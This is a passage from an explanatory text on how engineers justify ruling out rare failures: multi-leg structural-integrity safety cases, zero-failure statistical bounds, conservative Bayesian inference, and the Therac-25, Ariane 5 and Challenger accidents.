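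Bullough and colleagues therefore recommend a case with several "legs", each containing a conceptually different argument. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 22* (2025) applies this pattern to a new boiling water reactor. For each leg, the last column of the table gives an example of a problem that the leg could miss on its own.

| Line of argument | Support that GE Hitachi plans | What it could miss |
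|---|---|---|
| Good design and operating experience | Established design codes, lessons from earlier boiling water reactors | Bad steel in this particular vessel |
| Materials and manufacture | Control of the steel and its processing, inspection during manufacture | A crack that starts in service |
| Testing at the start of life | Pressure tests after manufacture and after installation | Steel that later becomes brittle |
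| Analysis of cracks over the vessel's life | Calculated crack growth, and proof that the vessel tolerates cracks | A load that nobody listed |
| Forewarning of failure | Repeated inspection, steel samples, leak detection | A crack that grows quickly between inspections |

The fourth leg assumes that the vessel may contain cracks. ONR accepts as a target that, at the end of its life, the vessel could tolerate a crack at least twice as large as the smallest one inspectors can reliably find, after allowing for deterioration in service. If they can reliably find a 10 mm crack and it could grow by 2 mm, the steel has to tolerate a 24 mm crack.

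GE Hitachi also acknowledges that it cannot rule out stress corrosion cracking over 60 years. This cracking, caused by tension and water chemistry acting together, has damaged parts of earlier boiling water reactors. GE Hitachi therefore relies on periodic inspection as well as resistant materials and control of the water's chemistry. In January 2025 its case consisted of claims and arguments, with the evidence to follow at the next stage of the regulator's assessment.

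Engineers use several arguments, called legs, in place of a failure rate because they have evidence for each leg but no data for a rate. They can test a steel sample or measure a crack without waiting for a vessel to burst. If one leg is mistaken, the others still give some reason to think the vessel will hold.

An analyst can still turn the legs into a number. In one method that Bullough and colleagues describe, the analyst gives each leg a score, called its Worth, based only on the information in that leg. A total above 7 corresponds to less than one failure in ten million years, so each point is a factor of ten. Legs scoring 3, 2 and 2.5 would together pass with 7.5. Adding the scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is justified only if the legs are independent.

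Complete independence between the legs is hard to achieve. In GE Hitachi's case, the crack analysis determines how small a crack the inspectors must be able to find. If the analyst overestimates the steel's toughness, the inspectors will look for cracks that are too large, and one error will weaken two legs. GE Hitachi plans to reduce this risk by measuring the material's toughness directly. ONR tells its inspectors to judge each leg separately and then look for anything that could undermine more than one. It does not find it plausible to claim a failure rate much lower than one in ten million to a hundred million vessel-years, and says that even a good case does not formally prove such a figure.

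The Belgian flaws show why the legs have to differ. The original factory inspections could have detected the flaws and should have reported them, and nobody has explained why they did not. The manufacturing leg had failed, but the Belgian regulator concluded that the vessels could tolerate the flaws and allowed both plants to continue operating.

The boilers at the older British station Sizewell A are a less reassuring example. In 1996, inspectors found cracks up to 25 mm deep and 4.4 m long in boiler shells 57 mm thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment when the boilers were built in the early 1960s. The inspectors had first checked a different set of welds, partly because those carried higher stresses, and found only minor defects there. The shells never burst, but the station had run for thirty years with boilers in much worse condition than the operator knew.

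ONR does not encourage cases of this kind. It accepts them only where the consequences of failure would be unacceptable or the operator cannot show that they would be acceptable, and it warns against using them to avoid analysing those consequences. They are also expensive. According to *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components*, a vendor with an established reactor design may have to add inspections and material tests for the British market, or even change the design. An exclusion usually saves a saw builder money, which is a reason to examine it more closely.

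### Practical elimination

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* covers a related term, "practical elimination". It applies to sequences of events that could lead to an early or a large release of radioactive material, whereas incredibility of failure is a claim about a component. A release is early if it leaves too little time for emergency measures outside the plant, and large if protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough.

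The designer can show either that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. For example, hydrogen released in an accident cannot burn inside a containment building filled with nitrogen, because there is no oxygen. This argument holds only while the building stays filled with nitrogen. There is no equally simple way to rule out a vessel rupture, so the designer has to show that it is extremely unlikely. GE Hitachi uses both terms for its vessel, describing its failure as practically eliminated and supporting this with the British legs of argument.

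On the second route, the designer has to show both that the probability is low and that there is good reason to trust the estimate, so a very low estimate from a doubtful model is not enough. *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), from the campaign group Joint Project, likewise says that nobody can claim practical elimination merely because a sequence falls below a general probability threshold.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

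Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), give a simple formula for this problem. They were concerned with very unlikely catastrophes, but the formula applies to any failure. Let X be the failure and A the statement that the argument against it is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A), the figure a safety analysis normally reports, is the probability of the failure if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of the failure if the argument has a serious flaw, such as a missing mechanism or a wrong load.

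Suppose an analyst calculates that a part has a one in a billion chance of failing in a year. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that a part with a flawed argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing. Then:

P(X) = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 10^-6

The failure is about a thousand times more likely than the analyst calculated. Almost all of the probability comes from the second term, so refining the first term would not help. Even if the analyst lowered it to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

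The main difficulty is that the last two numbers are themselves judgements, because nobody has data on how often arguments about brackets are flawed. If the chance of a flaw could be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of failure given a flaw anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, the answer ranges from about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in a billion. A critic can fairly say that the formula has replaced one doubtful number with two. The argument behind those two numbers could also be wrong.

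One reply is that leaving out the second term is also a judgement, and a worse one, because it sets the chance of a flaw to zero. Another is that the formula can be useful without exact numbers. If a flawed argument gives a one in a thousand chance of failure, the second term stays below one in a billion only if fewer than one argument in a million is flawed. Few engineers would claim that of their own work, so they can reject the one in a billion estimate without agreeing on a replacement.

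A firm sometimes also has evidence for the two numbers. For the first, it could count how many of its past exclusions it had to withdraw because of an error. For the second, it can look at how often ordinary parts fail when nobody has made a special case for them. Conventional pressure vessels fail about once in 100,000 years. If a nuclear vessel with a flawed case were no worse than that, and the chance of a flaw were 1 in 100, the second term would be at most one in ten million a year. That makes the British claim more believable than a bare calculation that gives the same figure. The comparison is rough, because conventional vessels do not have to withstand decades of neutron radiation.

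The formula also suggests where to put effort. An independent reviewer makes a flaw in the argument less likely to survive, and if one does survive, separate legs of argument make failure less likely. A second switch on its own bracket would do more than either, because it would keep the saw safe even if the whole argument about the first bracket were wrong.

### An exclusion record for the switch bracket

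The record below applies the seven steps to the saw. The design, measurements and tests in it are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Part | Bracket of the guard-door switch, drawing revision C |
| Failure mode | The bracket moves more than 1.5 mm or comes off, so that opening the door no longer opens the switch contact |
| Claim | Fewer than 2 such failures in ten million hours. This is a judgement; nobody has measured the rate. The switch and relay account for 5, and the buyer accepts 7 |
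| Vibration loosens the bolts | Mechanism removed for sliding and turning: the bracket sits in a slot 4 mm deep. Margin for lifting out: both bolts would have to unscrew by four turns, and neither moved in 200 hours at twice the vibration measured on the saw |
| The bracket cracks through fatigue | Margin: highest measured stress 14 megapascals; the steel withstands 70 indefinitely |
| Timber knocks the bracket | Mechanism removed: a steel cover encloses the bracket |
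| A fitter refits the bracket badly | Mechanism removed from routine work: fitters can replace the switch without touching the bracket |
| Rust weakens the bracket or bolts | Similarity: the same plated parts on 400 earlier saws, in indoor use for up to six years; no rust on the 30 examined |
| Outside this exclusion | Somebody defeats the switch on purpose (separate entry in the analysis) |
| Conditions of validity | Indoor use; at most 15,000 hours or eight years; vibration no higher than measured; cover in place; yearly check for rust and movement by the owner's maintenance fitter |
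| Independent challenge | A service engineer from another department asked a fitter to replace the switch. The fitter unbolted the bracket to reach the cable and left out the locking washers. The designer moved the cable entry, and a second fitter then replaced the switch with the bracket in place |
| Decision | Excluded for safety functions up to performance level d; signed and dated by the designer, the service engineer and the chief engineer |
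| Reopen if | Any bracket of this type moves or rusts; the motor, blade, bolts, plating or switch changes; a customer uses the saw outdoors. The chief engineer reviews service reports every quarter |

The independent challenge was the most useful step here. The designer had assumed that nobody would remove the bracket, but one afternoon with a fitter showed that someone would. The vibration and fatigue calculations would have looked just as convincing if the cable entry had stayed where it was.

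The case for excluding rust is the weakest. The oldest of the earlier saws have been in use for six years, and the new one may run for eight, so experience does not cover the last two years. The yearly check is meant to cover them. If the builder cannot rely on customers to do it, fitting stainless steel bolts and a stainless steel bracket would be better than writing a longer justification for the exclusion.

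## What can be claimed when no failure has been seen

Suppose none of the 400 earlier saws in the bracket's record has had a loose bracket. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a bracket that comes loose once in several million hours might produce the same record. It does make a high rate unlikely, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still be.

### The rule of three

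Let p be the probability that a single use ends in failure, and assume that p is the same for every use and that the uses are independent. The chance of one successful use is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

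p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 1,000 uses pass without a failure, the probability of failure per use is below about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6 in 1,000. One failure in the 1,000 uses would raise the 95% bound only to about 4.7 in 1,000, but it would be enough to refute an exclusion of that failure mode.

The 95% means that if p were above 3 in 1,000, a test of this length would show no failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below 3 in 1,000, which would also depend on how plausible a high p was before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress this difference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* because people base decisions on both kinds of confidence.

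The rule works for hours as well as uses. If all 400 saws had run for six years at the planned rate of 15,000 hours in eight years, they would have accumulated 4.5 million hours. With no loose bracket in that time, the bound is 3 divided by 4.5 million, or about 6.7 failures per ten million hours. The rate stated in the exclusion record is below 2 per ten million hours. To support that from experience alone, the builder would need 15 million failure-free hours, equivalent to 1,000 saws each running for the full eight years. The builder therefore has to use the slot, the bolts and the stress measurements to justify the rest of the claim.

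### Failure rates too low to test

By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours. Running day and night, a single unit would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 units would need about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

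They also checked whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each fix achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

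Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target can be reached in only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They modelled an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion more, the observer must first see a billion. An observer with strong earlier beliefs could claim more, but the claim would rest almost entirely on those beliefs. In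 one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must have more or less believed in the million before testing.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. Many people have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one and argue that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Requirements had meanwhile become harder to demonstrate. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands, while the figure for the European Pressurised Reactor, a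 newer design proposed for Britain, was one in a billion.

### Test driving, fleets and simulation

Road deaths are common enough to count but rare per mile. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat that rate. The times below assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

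| What the developer wants to show about deaths | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | about 500 years |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. All three rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would lower the requirement to about 64 million clean miles. More common events require much less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million clean miles are enough, which the same cars could cover in two months.

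In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called RAND's figure of 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. On the same assumptions, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing mass use. Evidence from a fleet of 100,000 would come only after that decision, when the public is already exposed to the risk. Strigini compares this with aviation, where accident statistics show that most large airliners turned out to be safe, but a certifier has to judge whether a new type will be an exception.

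A fleet can therefore confirm or refute an exclusion faster than a few test cars can, but its data come too late to justify the first sale. Its record is also easy to misread. Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion warns against comparing cars that drive only in low-risk conditions with averages for human drivers that include high-risk conditions, and against counting only crashes that were mostly the car's fault.

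Simulation can provide many trials before release. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The real miles were about 7% of the 275 million, while the simulated miles exceeded the 8.8 billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each result was correct.

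Testers can also simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use and then correct for having done so. This is a long-established statistical technique called importance sampling. Suppose hard braking at a short distance makes up 1 in 10,000 driving situations. The tester makes it half of all runs and counts each crash in it as 1/5,000 of a crash. Ten such crashes in 1,000 runs then give a crash probability of about 2 in a million per situation. Ordinary random testing would take about 500,000 runs to produce one crash. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, describes a 2026 paper that applies the technique to safety testing. DNV reports that it gave tighter bounds than random testing for an adaptive cruise control and for a drone that had to stay within a height range.

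The method helps most when the tester knows roughly where the failures are. In the braking example, the other 500 runs cover ordinary driving. If none of them crashed, the crash probability in ordinary driving could still be as high as 3 in 500 by the rule of three, so the tester needs some other reason to believe that ordinary driving is safe. DNV also says the result holds only if the simulator is realistic and the tester knows how often each situation occurs in use.

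### Putting a prior judgement into the calculation

The rule of three does not use what engineers knew before the test. Someone who has examined the saw's bracket may have good reason to think that it cannot come loose. Bayesian inference can include such a belief. The assessor states a prior distribution, describing how plausible each value of p was before the test, and then updates it with the test results. But after a test without failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and few assessors could justify the whole distribution.

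In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the prior compatible with those beliefs that gives the worst answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied an expert who claims a failure probability and states their confidence in the claim. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the failure probability, p, is at most 1 in 1,000. Without any tests, the worst case is that p is exactly 1 in 1,000 if the expert is right, and that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The expected value of p is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, eleven times the claimed figure. But a handful of successful tests is enough to rule out a system that always fails, so even a short test can improve the result considerably.

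Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a belief that suits an exclusion. The assessor states a probability θ (theta) that the fault is absent, in which case p is zero. With probability 1 − θ the fault is present, and the assessor says nothing about how often it causes a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior puts all of this remaining probability on a single value, q. After n uses without failure, the expected failure probability for the next use is:

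(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)^n / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n]

This is largest at an intermediate value of q. If q is high, a system with the fault would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the clean record nearly rules the fault out. The fault may well be present if q is very low, but it would rarely cause a failure. The table shows this for θ = 0.9 and 1,000 uses.

| q, if the fault is present | Chance of passing all 1,000 uses | Probability afterwards that the fault is present | Expected failure probability |
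|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.000005 × 10^-2 ≈ 5 × 10^-8 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.6 × 10^-5 |
| 1.04 in 1,000 | 35.3% | 3.8% | 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 9.1 × 10^-6 |

The third row is the worst case. Before the test, the probability that the fault is present is 0.1. A system with the fault and q = 0.00104 passes 1,000 uses with probability 0.353, so the probability that the fault is present but stays hidden is 0.0353. Adding the 0.9 for a system without the fault gives a 0.9353 probability of a clean test. After a clean test, the probability that the fault is present is therefore 0.0353/0.9353, or 3.8%, and multiplying by q gives an expected failure probability of 3.9 × 10^-5. If the assessor starts with θ = 0.5, the worst q is about 0.00128 and the result is 2.8 × 10^-4, about seven times as high.

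These results are far lower than the 3 in 1,000 from the rule of three, but that figure is a 95% bound and these are expected values, averaged over all the values p might take. An expected value is the right number for estimating future losses. With θ = 0.9, for example, the chance of a failure in the next 100 uses is at most about 0.4%. However, p could well be higher than its expected value.

Nor can an assessor read a 95% bound off the same worst-case prior. In the third row, the probability that the fault is absent has risen to 96.2%, which would suggest a 95% bound of zero. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this mistake, because the prior that is worst for one measure may be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues worked out the worst case for a bound. If p is either zero, with probability θ, or unknown, their method gives:

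p ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / n

For 1,000 uses, the bound is 0.75 in 1,000 with θ = 0.9 and 2.9 in 1,000 with θ = 0.5. An assessor who is only half convinced that the fault is absent gets almost the same bound as the rule of three gives.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. They let θ be the probability that the cars are already 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A more sceptical assessor, with θ = 0.1, needs 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. Neither assessor can use a clean record to claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because neither stated a belief about death rates lower than that.

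The method can also predict how long a system will run without failing. The observer who knew nothing gave a program a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already had. With θ = 0.5, Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case for the same prediction is above 80%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends these worst-case predictions.

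Strigini and Povyakalo credit Littlewood and Rushby with showing how the probability that a component is perfect can help in assessing a system with a backup. Suppose a complicated controller fails once in 1,000 demands and a much simpler backup has a 90% chance of being free of faults. The pair can fail only if the controller fails and the backup has a fault. If these two events are independent, the probability that the pair fails is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand, and we can calculate this limit without estimating how often a faulty backup would fail.

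### What could justify θ

A probability of 0.9 that a system is free of a fault is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from history and asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of the fault. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor with no other knowledge. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 0.9, and 98 out of 98 give 0.99. The formula treats the projects as alike, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

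Another possible source of evidence is the performance of the checks themselves. If a developer knows roughly how many faults its programs contain before verification and what share verification catches, it can estimate the chance that none are left. But Strigini and Povyakalo note that nobody ever knows for certain that a past product was free of faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any. They suggest replacing "no fault" with "a failure probability very close to zero". A more practical obstacle is missing records. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

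Expert opinion alone is poor support for θ. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn how reliable the good ones were.

For the saw bracket, the best support for θ is the argument about mechanisms, together with the firm's record with such arguments. If the firm had to withdraw 3 of its last 60 exclusions, a θ above 0.95 would be hard to defend, and θ should perhaps be lower because other mistaken exclusions may not have been discovered.

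A well-supported θ is not enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software with a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic fault. This software could satisfy a literal reading of a rule that no such failure should be expected in the life of the fleet. But if a fault, when present, would cause a crash on 1% of flights, the 10% chance of a fault makes the expected rate one crash in 1,000 flights. Testing also has to show that failures would be rare if the software does have a fault.

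Littlewood and Strigini report that some experienced engineers whom they respect object to putting probabilities on design faults at all, because they think the numbers are impossible to obtain and invite self-delusion. An assessor could indeed choose θ to produce the answer a customer wants. But excluding a failure mode without giving a number amounts to setting θ to 1. If the assessor writes down 0.9 instead, a reviewer can ask where it came from and check whether using 0.5 would change the decision.

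### Assumptions behind every bound

These calculations assume that the trials were independent, that future use resembles the test, that the system stays the same, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. If any assumption is false, the bound can be far too low.

Trials that depend on one another provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the builder opens the saw's guard door 1,000 times in 20 sessions of 50. If the temperature in the workshop decides whether the switch works, all 50 openings in a session succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. Repeating a software test can add no evidence at all, because a program in the same state gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative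 Bayesian inference to tests that may depend on one another.

A changed operational profile introduces situations that the test did not cover. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider a program that recognises German stop signs but may be used in France. They count every use outside the intended situation as a failure, because nobody can test all the other situations. If 1 use in 100 falls outside the tested conditions, a bound of 0.3% becomes 0.003 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 1.3%, and further testing inside those conditions cannot bring it below 1%. The probability θ can remain valid after some changes of this kind. A fault-free program stays fault-free when familiar inputs become more frequent, but new kinds of input may expose something that nobody counted as a fault before.

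Changing the system weakens a claim based on failure-free operation just as much, and developers change learned components often. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets new software. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further driving. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had a 90% belief that the old version was extremely safe and has only a weaker belief about the new one. Parts can also change as they age. A hundred saws that each run for 1,000 hours provide 100,000 hours of experience, but they don't show whether a bracket will crack after 10,000 hours.

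Undetected failures make a record look clean when it isn't. If the people running a test notice only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, from 3 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. If they cannot notice a failure at all, no number of uses gives any bound. For example, the contact in a saw's door switch may have welded shut months ago, but if workers always stop the blade with the off button before they open the door, the record will count every opening as a success.

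## Accidents and experiments that test such judgements

The saw bracket is an invented example, but investigators have reconstructed real cases in which a failure happened after people had judged that it would not. Three of the best documented involve a hospital radiation machine, the Ariane 5 rocket and the Space Shuttle. Psychologists have also run experiments on how well people notice omissions from a fault tree and how far to trust a confident expert.

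### Therac-25: a fault tree without software errors

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the electron mode did, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient would receive a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection.

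AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, quote its three assumptions:

- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
- Software does not degrade through wear or fatigue.
- Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles.

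The analysts assigned a probability of 10^-11 to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10^-9 to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

The second assumption is true, but it doesn't make software safe, because software failures are systematic. The analysts apparently estimated only how often the hardware would make the computer choose wrongly, and used that figure as if it covered every cause.

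Testing could not have supported such numbers either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had failed in that time, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 1.1 per 1,000 hours.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. The best understood cases are two at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Each time, the experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then quickly moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. If an operator made the correction fast enough, the program could finish setting up the treatment without taking the change fully into account. The first patient should have received 180 rads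 but got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The console reported an underdose because the radiation had saturated the sensors. Both patients died of their injuries.

The fault depended on how people used the machine, so slow typists never encountered it. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could trigger it at will, and AECL could not reproduce it until he told its engineer to type faster.

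Earlier, after the first overdose, at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. Seven weeks after the Marietta accident, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL suspected a faulty position switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". It also told the US Food and Drug Administration that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause.

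That claim of a 100,000-fold improvement also did harm. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed she was overdosed, because AECL had fitted new safety devices and quoted that figure. AECL sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases.

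Another sign went unrecognised at the University of Chicago, which used a Therac-20 for teaching. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there worked out that students were triggering the same software error by correcting entries in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam, so the error was only a nuisance. The older machine's good record therefore depended on both the software and the interlocks, many of which AECL had removed from the newer machine. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself.

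According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL's analysis after the accidents gave every software event a generic failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, based on the machine's history. If the 1983 figure of 10^-11 was also per hour, the new one was ten million times higher. A single rate for every kind of software error is crude, but it keeps software failure in the fault tree, where it can influence the design. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection could not establish with much confidence the reliability of two functions, beam scanning and energy selection, so AECL added interlocks for them that work without the computer.

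### Ariane 5: an exclusion that had held on Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. Its guidance relied on two identical units, called inertial reference systems, that measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a running spare. Both shut down within about 0.05 seconds of each other. The active unit then sent out diagnostic information, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

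Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reports the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired. A variable related to horizontal velocity had grown too large for the program to convert it into an integer. The designers had foreseen this kind of failure, checked every operation that could cause it, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They had also set a target of using at most 80% of the computer's capacity, which gave them a reason not to protect every variable.

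The designers ruled out the possibility that the variable would exceed its limit, and their reason looked respectable on paper. It held on Ariane 4, which used practically the same unit, because the variable cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The exclusion was valid only for a certain flight path, but the designers had not fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

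The part of the program that failed aligned the unit before launch. On earlier Arianes it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, so running the alignment after lift-off served no purpose. Lions presumes that the engineers kept this feature because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

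The spare unit gave no protection, since it ran the same program on the same data. Lions traces the decision to shut a unit down after any error to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting a unit down makes sense when a part breaks at random, because a healthy spare can take over, but a design error affects both units, so both shut down even though their hardware works. The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

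The Lions inquiry board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. A ground test using simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the failure before launch, but nobody ran one. The project had originally planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. Although the board accepted the technical reasons for this, it saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

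If the record had stated that the exclusion was valid only for Ariane 4's trajectory, the Ariane 5 engineers would have had a reason to reconsider it.

### The Space Shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

The shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

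The disagreement was just as wide for the main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines fail on a mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, too few flights to show whether the chance of a loss per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The probability of 24 flights without a loss was about 79% if the first estimate was right and nearly 100% if the second was. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the chance of a loss per flight was below about 1 in 8.

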